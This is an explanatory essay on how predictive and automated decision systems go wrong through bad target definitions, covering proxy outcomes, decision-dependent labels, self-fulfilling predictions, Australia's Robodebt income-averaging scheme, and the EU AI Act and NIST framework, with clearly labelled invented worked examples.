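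*Swapping* replaces one outcome with another, as CarCorp did when it switched from dealers' decisions to credit scores. Another researcher wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but found it hard to predict and switched to kidney function. The new target worked better partly because the model's inputs included measurements closely related to the researcher's definition of kidney disease. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a tool for a clinic.

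*Bridging* replaces a measure that is hard to collect with one that is easier to collect, after checking that the two agree. The tutoring company had reading test scores from only a few schools, so it trained a model to estimate them from how pupils behaved in an early lesson. It checked the estimates against the real scores, then used the estimates to find out whether rewritten lessons helped weak readers.

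*Refining* keeps the outcome but adjusts its definition. One data scientist needed rules to identify which animals in veterinary records had a particular disease. Vets can recognise diabetes in a dog they examine, but they found it hard to say which database entries indicated diabetes. The data scientist drafted a rule, and a vet read clinical notes to find cases where it was wrong. They then changed the rule, for instance by adding a condition about white blood cell counts. They repeated this process 20 to 30 times, until the rule captured the main features of the disease, and accepted that about 10% of the labels would be wrong.

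The veterinary case is the most encouraging of the five, because a domain expert compared the label with real cases before the team relied on it. It also shows that a good label can take a lot of expert time, even when the disease is fairly well defined.

The interviewees were much stricter about accuracy than about validity. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance. One would continue with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a common scale, which means that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one at least 70% of the time. They adjusted the standard for validity to the circumstances, and accepted a less valid target when a better one would have been complicated or expensive. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because accuracy is a single number, while judging validity requires several kinds of evidence.

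A team that has a fixed standard for accuracy but a flexible one for validity tends to choose targets that are easier to predict over better ones. If a model scores 0.66 on the better target and 0.74 on a worse one, a team with a cut-off of 0.7 will choose the worse one, and its reported accuracy will go up. Guerdan and colleagues found signs in several projects that people had lowered their standards for validity to gain accuracy or simplicity. They recommend that teams agree on a minimum for every criterion before they start. They argue against making teams settle the target before training any model, because people often notice a problem, or a better option, only when they see results. Teams can follow both recommendations as long as every new target has to pass the same checks as the one it replaces.

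The sample was fifteen people recruited through the researchers' professional networks, so it cannot show how common any of this is. The participants were also describing their own work, and the vets, teachers and doctors they worked with might describe it differently.

### Questions to ask about a proxy

The cost algorithm lacked what social scientists call *construct validity*, which is how well a measure captures the concept it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and add reliability, or whether repeated measurements agree. They stress that validity is a matter of degree.

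Their tests work well as questions for comparing two proxies. Suppose the college wants to identify students who will end up without a degree, which is a separate question from whether a meeting would help them. Of 1,000 first-years in an old intake, 200 did not re-enrol and 160 earned under half their credits. The college traced all 1,000 six years later and found that 190 had no degree from anywhere. These numbers are all invented.

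| Test | Question | Did not re-enrol (200) | Earned under half the credits (160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Would a second measurement give the same label? | 30 labels change if staff check in November instead of September | 5 labels change when late marks arrive |
| Face validity | Do the labels look right to people who know the students? | Tutors agree with 11 out of 20 | Tutors agree with 15 out of 20 |
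| Content validity | Does the proxy cover all of the construct and nothing else? | Includes transfers and sick leave, omits later departures | Omits students who pass but run out of money |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with a better measure of the same thing? | 110 of the 200 had no degree after six years | 120 of the 160 had no degree after six years |
| Discriminant validity | Is it partly measuring something else? | 80 of the 200 graduated from another college | 25 of the 160 had a reduced timetable for health reasons |
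| Predictive and hypothesis validity | Does it fit other facts that should go with it? | 12% had asked for hardship money, against 10% of other students | 24% had asked, against 8% of other students |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Transferring students take up advisers' time | Lecturers may feel pressure to pass weak students |

Low credits look like the better proxy, since 75% of the students with that label ended up without a degree, compared with 55% of those who did not re-enrol. But the table also shows that 80 of the students who did not re-enrol had transferred. If the college obtains other institutions' enrolment records and removes these transfers, 120 students remain, of whom 110 (92%) had no degree. The corrected proxy is more precise than low credits, although it still misses the 80 students who left later. The table does not show how accurately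 a model predicts either proxy.

Some of these checks take very little work. Jacobs and Wallach describe a fault in Universal Credit, the UK's main welfare benefit. The system measured monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window. A person whose £1,000 salary arrived on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits. A reliability test that moved the window by a few days and compared the totals would have revealed the error.

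The convergent test can mislead if the comparison measure has the same flaw. COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but that would not show that any of them measures crime, because some people commit crimes without being caught and police arrest some innocent people.

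For the health-cost algorithm, the decisive check was the predictive one, which tests whether patients with equal scores are equally ill. In principle, it required no new data collection because the algorithm's inputs included diagnosis codes. Researchers still use these tests on newer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies them to AI models that grade other models' output.

### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

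Every proxy is imperfect, so a team that insisted on a perfect one would never build anything. Collecting better data also has drawbacks, sometimes for the people the system is meant to help. Pupils, for example, would lose lessons to extra tests. Guerdan and colleagues report that their interviewees asked only whether a target was fit for its purpose, not whether it was ideal. This is a sensible standard, but someone has to check that the target meets it.

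The tutoring company had good reason to rely on its estimate of reading ability. It used the estimate to judge whether rewritten lessons worked, so an error about one child did that child little harm. It had also compared the estimate with real test scores. The data scientist considered this use low-stakes and would have wanted stronger evidence for a use such as university admissions.

The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. If the veterinary rule mislabels 10% of cases roughly at random, a study of how common a disease is may need only a small correction. But if nearly all the errors are in mild cases, a model trained on the labels will learn to miss the disease in its early stages, when treatment might do the most good. A team can look for such patterns by having an expert review a random sample of cases and comparing error rates across groups.

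A proxy with known faults may still be better than whatever people would otherwise use. Coots and colleagues argue that health algorithms should be judged by what happens to patients. By that standard, a hospital that now fills its programme by informal referral might do better with a flawed score, but it would have to compare the results of the two methods before assuming so.

The cost algorithm had none of these defences when Obermeyer and colleagues examined it. It influenced who received extra care, its errors fell more heavily on one group, and the manufacturer confirmed the problem only after outsiders had found it. An insurer could use the same predictions to set next year's budget without difficulty, because cost is what it needs to predict. Obermeyer proposed to the Senate that developers who predict cost should have to call it cost. A hospital that buys a "predicted spending" score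 is more likely to ask whether spending is a good way to choose patients.

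## Accounting for the decisions already in the data

A model can predict the exact outcome its users care about and still mislead them. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The project's systems predicted death itself rather than a proxy for it, yet one of them produced a readable rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

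The rule described a real pattern, as *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home, where they would have been in much greater danger.

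This is an example of *decision dependency*, in which decisions made at the time shaped the recorded outcomes, so people who got help look low-risk because of that help.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records they scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The team assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and knew several ways to correct it. But nobody could inspect the networks to find out what else they had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also get unusually aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, where they could correct the asthma effect by changing one number.

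Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate but still readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. It showed the asthma pattern again and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. The team suspected that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before changing the model.

Like the health-cost algorithm, the uncorrected model is still useful for some purposes. In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

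### Two kinds of risk

Zhang and Coston (2026) express the difference in symbols in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*. Let X be what an office knows about a case when it decides, and let T be 1 if it intervened and 0 if not. Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome the case would have had without the intervention. E stands for an average.

- E[Y | X] is the average recorded outcome among cases with features X, given whatever the office decided at the time.
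- E[Y(0) | X] is the average outcome the same cases would have had if the office had not intervened in any of them.

Someone deciding where to intervene usually needs the second quantity. Standard training estimates the first.

In this invented example, a child-protection office received reports about 2,000 families and investigated some of them. The outcome is whether a family is reported again within six months.

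| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families the office investigated | 800 | 100 |
| New reports among them | 80 (10%) | 15 (15%) |
| Families it did not investigate | 200 | 900 |
| New reports among them | 80 (40%) | 180 (20%) |
| Recorded risk | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 195 of 1,000 (19.5%) |
| Risk without investigation | 40% | 20% |

The last row assumes that within each group, the families the office investigated were otherwise similar to the rest. If so, group A's risk without an investigation is twice group B's, even though group B's recorded risk is higher.

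Suppose the office gets the same mix of families next year and can investigate 1,000 of them. If it follows the recorded risk and investigates all of group B, it can expect 150 new reports from group B and 400 from group A, or 550 in total. If it investigates group A instead, it can expect 300. The staff's own choices led to 355, so following a model of recorded risk would lead to 195 more reports.

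That model would do better in ordinary testing because its predictions of 16% and 19.5% match the records exactly. A model that predicts 40% and 20% seems to overstate group A's risk by 24 percentage points.

### Deriving the remedy

The recorded risk is a mixture of two rates:

E[Y | X] = P(T=0 | X) × E[Y | X, T=0] + P(T=1 | X) × E[Y | X, T=1]

For group A, this is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. The second term reflects the effect of past investigations, so the remedy is to leave it out:

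E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T=0] = E[Y | X, T=0]

The first equals sign holds only if, among cases with the same recorded features, those the office investigated would have had the same average outcome without an investigation as those it didn't investigate. The second holds because the recorded outcome of a case that wasn't investigated is, by definition, its outcome without an investigation. Developers can therefore train the model only on cases that weren't investigated.

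They can also use weights. Each untreated case gets the weight w = 1 / P(T=0 | X), each treated case gets zero, and

E[Y(0) | X] = E[wY | X]

In group A, the office left one family in five alone, so each of those families counts five times. Their 80 new reports become 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. In group B, it left nine families in ten alone, so each counts 1/0.9 times, and their 180 reports become 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Weights can also help when training a model. Group B makes up half of all families but 82% of the untreated ones, so without weights, a model too simple to fit both groups well would mostly fit group B.

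Both versions depend on the same three assumptions: no unrecorded reason for the decision also affects the outcome, some cases of every kind went untreated, and one family's investigation doesn't change another family's outcome. When these assumptions hold, decision dependency is easier to fix than a bad proxy, which is partly why Zhang and Coston chose it to test whether AI assistants notice such problems. The assistants often don't unless someone explains the problem.

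### How the assumptions fail

Suppose call workers investigated the group A families whose callers sounded most frightened, but did not record how the callers sounded. Without an investigation, perhaps 60% of those 800 families would have had a new report. Group A's true risk would then be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, but the remedy would still give an estimate of 40%. As with the college's register, collecting more data of the same kind cannot reveal the error.

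The other main assumption fails if the office investigates every report about a baby. There are then no uninvestigated babies to learn from, and calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. A model trained on older children will still produce a number for a baby, but that number is a guess. If the office left alone two babies out of 1,000, each would get a weight of 500, and a new report about one of them would change the estimated risk by 50 percentage points. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) suggests leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, since staff don't need a score for them. That is sensible unless someone plans to use the model to relax the rule that every report about a baby is investigated.

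Both assumptions are in doubt for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because recovery looks unlikely, the patient dies and nobody can learn whether they would have woken up. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines several ways to train a model when these outcomes are unknown.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients from one centre. For 1,429 of them, the outcome under continued treatment is unknown, either because staff limited treatment or because another condition, such as organ failure, intervened. If all of these patients were recorded as unable to recover, a model would largely learn to predict when doctors limit treatment.

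The researchers therefore trained one model on only the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, which is close to the recommended remedy. It ranked those patients well, with a score of 0.88. For the other patients, the researchers compared its predictions with estimates from at least three experts per patient, which Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had collected for *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. The model's estimates of the chance of recovery differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points and tended to be much higher.

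A likely reason is that 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, while doctors tended to limit treatment for patients who looked worse. The model had only a few inputs, such as age, heart rhythm and a movement score, so it probably missed much of what doctors saw at the bedside. But nobody can check whether the model or the experts were right, and the experts may share the pessimism that led their colleagues to stop treatment. A second model, trained to match the experts' estimates closely, came within about five points of them. It ranked the patients with known outcomes as well as the first model did but gave them far less accurate probabilities.

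### What the people who made the decisions know

A statistician can count the untreated cases in each group but cannot tell from the records that call workers were listening to the caller's voice. Kern and colleagues observe that administrative data rarely reveal the detailed rules caseworkers followed, and that checking causal assumptions often requires domain experts. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe past decisions as a mixture of institutional policy, priority categories and staff discretion. A manager may know the policy but not how staff used their discretion, so developers should also talk to the people who took the calls. Useful questions include:

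- What would make you investigate a report that looks mild on the form? The answer may reveal an unrecorded reason.
- Which reports do you always investigate? There will be no untreated cases of these kinds.
- Does the decision depend on who is on duty or how busy the office is? If so, similar families got different decisions for reasons unrelated to their risk, which helps the analysis.
- When did the rules last change? Older records may reflect different reasons.

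Staff knowledge can narrow the range of possible answers even when an assumption fails. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, uses such a range to estimate what would have happened if an algorithm had made the decisions alone. Where staff had investigated but the algorithm would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which gives a best case for the algorithm. Where staff had not investigated but the algorithm would have, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigating.

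We can do a similar calculation for the invented office if we assume only that investigating a family never makes a new report more likely. Without investigations, between 10% and 100% of group A's 800 investigated families would have had a new report, so the risk for the whole group is between 16% and 88%. For group B, the range is 19.5% to 28%. Because these ranges overlap, we cannot tell from the records alone which group is riskier.

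Suppose the call workers confirm that in both groups they investigated the families that worried them most, and their worries were generally justified. The investigated families in group A would then have had new reports at least as often as the families that weren't investigated, so group A's risk is at least 40%. Group B's is still at most 28%. We can then conclude that group A is riskier, even though the staff had reasons for their decisions that they never recorded.

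If staff cannot explain their decisions, an experiment may help. Random allocation keeps hidden reasons from influencing the decisions, but Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to collect better data. Kern and colleagues mention natural experiments as another option, such as a policy that reaches some regions before others.

### Screening calls in Allegheny County

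Coston and colleagues tested the remedy on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, meaning open an investigation. The records contained over 1,000 facts per call, and the outcome was another referral within six months. The researchers trained one model on all calls and another only on calls that workers had screened out, then compared them in three ways.

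| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Against all recorded outcomes | The model trained on all calls looks better |
| Against outcomes of screened-out calls only | The two look about equal |
| Against estimated outcomes without investigation, for all calls | The model trained on screened-out calls looks better |

The third test uses a *doubly robust* estimate. It predicts each case's outcome without an investigation, written ŝ(X), and corrects the predictions using the weighted errors on untreated cases:

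average of [ŝ(X) + w(Y − ŝ(X))]

Suppose the prediction for group A in the invented example is 30%, which is too low. The rate among the 200 untreated families is 40%, so the prediction is off by 10 points. These families make up a fifth of the group and each has a weight of five, so the correction adds 10 points and gives the right answer. The name means that the estimate can still be right if either the predictions or the weights are wrong, but not both.

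This test cannot independently confirm the remedy's assumptions because it relies on them too. In simulated data, where the researchers knew every outcome with and without treatment, testing against recorded outcomes again favoured the wrong model. They also compared the two models' predictions with social workers' later decisions, such as placing a child outside the home. If social workers judge risk competently, the children they placed should on average have had the highest risk and the screened-out children the lowest. The model trained on screened-out calls ranked the groups in this order. The other model rated more of the screened-out children as high-risk than of any other group.

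At the county's screening rate of about half of all calls, the model trained on all calls would have screened out nearly 50% of the children whom social workers later placed outside the home, compared with 27% for the other model. These figures come from past records, and no child went without an investigation because of either model. Placement is also a human decision, so it doesn't prove that a child was in danger. The model trained on all calls scored 0.48 at predicting placement, slightly worse than guessing. The other model scored 0.62, which is better but still far from reliable.

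Decision dependency can also make a fair model look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring always works but clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flags pass after tutoring.

### Patients whom nobody tested

Sometimes a decision determines whether a person's outcome is recorded, rather than the outcome itself. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed was building a model to find patients at a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut. The model predicted test results well, but the data scientist then realised that doctors had only tested patients who already looked ill, while the clinic would use the model on everyone who came in. The team considered several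 workarounds, found none feasible and abandoned the project.

Weighting would probably not have fixed the model, because doctors may have ordered tests for symptoms they never recorded, and some kinds of patients may never have had a test. The accuracy score did not reveal the problem because the evaluation data had the same gap.

*A model for predicting celiac disease among undiagnosed subjects* describes a Norwegian model built instead from a health study of the general population, with 465 newly diagnosed cases among about 52,000 adults. The model's score was 0.84. People who volunteer for a health study may differ from those who don't, but the data did not depend on a doctor suspecting the disease. The drawback is that the study had to be large, because fewer than one participant in 100 had the disease.

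### Predictions that make themselves true

Once staff use a model, its predictions influence their decisions, which shape the next set of records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about a machine that takes over the work of failing lungs. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 0%. If the machine improves, nobody will find out whether it could now save these patients.

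A successful model can look less accurate than it is. If a warning of dangerously low blood pressure leads doctors to give fluids in time, the patient's pressure never drops and the warning looks like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that prompt the most effective treatments may therefore look the least accurate. A hospital might then switch off a useful warning system, or retrain it on the new records, which would train it to classify such patients as safe.

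*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model's accuracy can even rise as it harms patients. In its main example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the cancer patients with the shortest expected survival. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 patients of each kind:

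| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Six-month survival when the model decides | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's ranking score improves because the two groups are now further apart.

Checking whether the predicted percentages are still correct does not solve the problem. The paper proves that if they are correct both before and after a hospital starts using the model, either the model changed no treatments or it changed them only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model's percentages should therefore become incorrect, but so will a harmful model's. The proof covers a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no fact. The paper recommends testing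 whether a model helps by giving it to some caregivers, chosen at random, and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

Most of these examples are hypothetical, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, notes that medical researchers have observed self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions. People may also adapt to predictions about themselves. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same choice five times and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as people's choices moved towards its predictions. The task was artificial, so the result is only weak evidence about how, for example, a student would respond to learning that their school considers them likely to drop out.

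*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. The college will face this trade-off after its first year of meetings with advisers. If the meetings work, students with falling attendance will re-enrol more often, and a model trained on the new records may rate such students as safe. The college should therefore record whom it invited, when and why. A lottery among eligible students would help here too, because chance alone would decide whom the college invited.

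## Checking the definition against the law and the rules

Most of the errors described so far arose because a model learned from flawed or misleading records. Software that doesn't learn from data can also have a bad problem definition, for example if it misstates a legal rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to work out whether people on benefits owed the government money, but it calculated a different quantity from the one the law specified.

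### From annual income to a fortnightly debt

Australia pays income support every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Some people report less than they earned, so the government overpays them. Robodebt was meant to find and recover these overpayments. The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and planned to start with 866,857 possible overpayments from three past tax years.

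The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, set out how the scheme worked in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints:

1. The Department of Human Services obtained employers' figures for each recipient's income from the tax office and compared them with what the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online.
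3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year.
4. If this averaged income was too high for the benefit the recipient had received, the software recorded a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty and call in debt collectors.

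The department had compared tax records with declarations for years, but mainly to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to check. After September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week and treated the tax figure as proof of a debt. A mismatch is a reasonable basis for choosing which files to check but poor evidence that someone owes money, because an annual figure does not show when in the year the person earned the income.

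Let b(y) be the benefit due to someone who earned y in a fortnight. For each fortnight on benefit, the two calculations are

true overpayment = amount paid − b(income in that fortnight)

Robodebt's overpayment = amount paid − b(Y / N)

where Y is the income the employer reported and N is the number of fortnights in the reported period.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on a benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight for anyone earning up to A$200, and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that. The real rates were different. The person correctly reports earning nothing while on the benefit and receives A$600 each fortnight.

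The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would be due only A$200, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights. The resulting debt is A$5,200, or A$5,720 with the penalty, although the person owes nothing.

The table compares this person with two others who also earned A$26,000, claimed for the same 13 fortnights and reported no income.

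| Earned per fortnight before claiming | Earned per fortnight while on benefit | Averaged income | Robodebt's figure, before penalty | True debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$5,200 | A$0 |
| A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |
| A$500 | A$1,500 | A$1,000 | A$5,200 | A$7,800 |

The tax records are accurate, but they are identical for all three people. As with the college's register, no calculation on those records alone can tell the people apart. Exact employment dates would have protected the first person, because the software would then have put all the income before the claim. But employers did not have to give the tax office dates more precise than the tax year.

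### Who knew that the assumption was false

In Zave and Jackson's scheme, Robodebt relied on the false domain assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the assumption fits students particularly badly because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

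The department also assumed, in effect, that people who did not dispute a figure had no grounds to dispute it. Its own pilots in 2015 should have raised doubts, because only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact. Some letters went to addresses that were years out of date. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

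Almost anyone who had done casual work could have pointed out that earnings vary, and so could the staff who used to check the files. The department consulted no outside welfare organisations about how the scheme might affect people. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to the minister about the averaging in December 2016. Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned about it in 2017 and thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that". According to The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter'* (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the first compensation settlement said it should have been "obvious" that many recipients had no stable income.

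The health-cost algorithm's developers may never have met anyone who knew about unequal access to care. That explanation does not work for Robodebt, because government lawyers identified the problem before Cabinet approved the scheme. The inquiry's overview in the Tasmanian Times describes what happened to their advice and to later warnings.

| When | Advice or ruling | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
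| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that the law looks at actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply | Told ministers in February 2015 that the law would have to change, then wrote in the March proposal for Cabinet that it would not |
| Early 2017 | A lawyer in the same department wrote that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", without citing any law or case | Gave this advice to the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme |
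| Various dates | Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them | Corrected those cases and carried on averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Never had the draft finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | Tried to end that case by recalculating the debt, and sought a further opinion |
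| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings | Settled a second case and, in November, stopped raising debts on averages alone |

The March 2015 proposal avoided the legal question by leaving out the averaging and falsely stating that the department would not change how it assessed income. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers and officials then cited this report whenever anyone questioned the scheme's legality.

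It took years to establish how much of this was deliberate. In 2021 the judge was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The inquiry later found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

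The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action led to a further A$112 million in payments in 2022. After the inquiry, the claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement, and the Federal Court approved an additional A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments by March 2027 but will not start paying individually assessed claims until mid-2028.

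### Comparing the definition with the legal text

Before it has any data, a team can look for this kind of error by writing down the relevant law next to what the system will do.

| Question | The law | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| What quantity matters? | Actual income in each fortnight | Average income over the period the employer reported |
| When do the two differ? | | When earnings vary, or the reported period is longer than the time worked |
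| Who has to establish the debt? | The department, with evidence | The recipient had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier |
| What allows the department to demand information? | A formal notice under specific provisions | Letters that read like demands ("You need to tell us") but cited no such power |
| When can it charge a penalty? | When the evidence shows that the recipient failed to report income | Automatically, once averaging produced a debt |

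The last three rows cover parts of the scheme that a data scientist might not consider part of the problem definition, but that a benefits lawyer would probably ask about first. The comparison needs both kinds of expertise because the programmer may not know that the law forbids averaging income, and the lawyer may not realize that the software does it.

### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives legal consequences to a system's stated purpose. Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", usually the company that develops the system. The definition includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

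Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system's intended purpose largely determines whether it counts as one. Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as education, employment, credit and policing. If a company sold the college's dropout model for choosing whom to invite to advisory meetings, that use would probably not be on the list. Deciding whom to admit is on the list, so the same model would be high-risk if the company sold it for admissions. Under Article 25, a college that bought the model for advising and then used it for admissions would take on the provider's duties.

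This gives providers a reason to describe a purpose narrowly. Legislators have partly addressed the problem for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, generally lets the provider determine whether a system has a safety purpose. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, whatever the provider calls it.

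Article 10(2)(d) of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring a check on proxies. Providers that train high-risk systems must examine their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The developers of a health-cost algorithm would have to write down that they were using spending to represent need, and a reviewer could then at least challenge that choice.

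Article 27 puts a separate duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system. Before first use, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* for most high-risk systems on the list. It has to describe:

- how the organisation will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
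- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how staff will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

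The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits, which describes the scheme exactly. But the Act applies only to AI systems, and its twelfth recital excludes software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Robodebt's averaging was a rule of that kind. An agency that relies on the Act to decide which definitions to check could therefore miss a simple arithmetic rule that harms hundreds of thousands of people.

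### A voluntary framework and a budget rule

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that covers more of the problem definition. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes "map" as establishing a system's context, after which an organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

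Several parts of this function describe checks that would have helped in earlier cases. Under Map 1.1, organisations document the intended purposes, the assumptions behind them and the "context-specific laws, norms and expectations". Map 1.2 covers bringing in people from different disciplines and recording that they took part, and Map 1.6 covers obtaining requirements from the relevant people. Map 2.3 includes "construct validation", the check that the health-cost algorithm lacked. A team that followed Map 1.1 for Robodebt would have had to document both the averaging assumption and the Social Security Act, ideally together.

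NIST warns that the actions in its framework "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may choose which ones to follow. The framework is also being revised. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the institute in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other topics. This may change Map 1.2, which currently mentions both demographic diversity and expertise in the field.

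Australia now has a more specific rule for its public agencies, which applies whether or not a proposal involves AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new policy proposal in the budget process state whether it needs a change in the law "in order to be lawfully implemented". The commission said any legal advice on that question should accompany the proposal when it goes to other agencies or Cabinet ministers, along with a statement of whether the government's own solicitors agree. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the inquiry's recommendations on the budget process.

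### Better definitions or more paperwork

Robodebt is a reason to doubt that a written statement is enough. The 2015 proposal contained a false statement about legislation. An outside review of the definition produced a favourable report, which helped the scheme survive for two more years. Officials who wanted the savings treated the statement and the review as obstacles to get past.

The new budget rule is stronger because it requires the advice itself as well as a summary. If ministers had received the 2014 advice with the proposal, they would have seen that it contradicted the claim that no new law was needed. Even so, legal advice is reliable only if the lawyers receive an accurate description of the plan. The inquiry found that officials deliberately withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. Those instructions would have shown that the plan had not changed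 since the lawyers objected to it.

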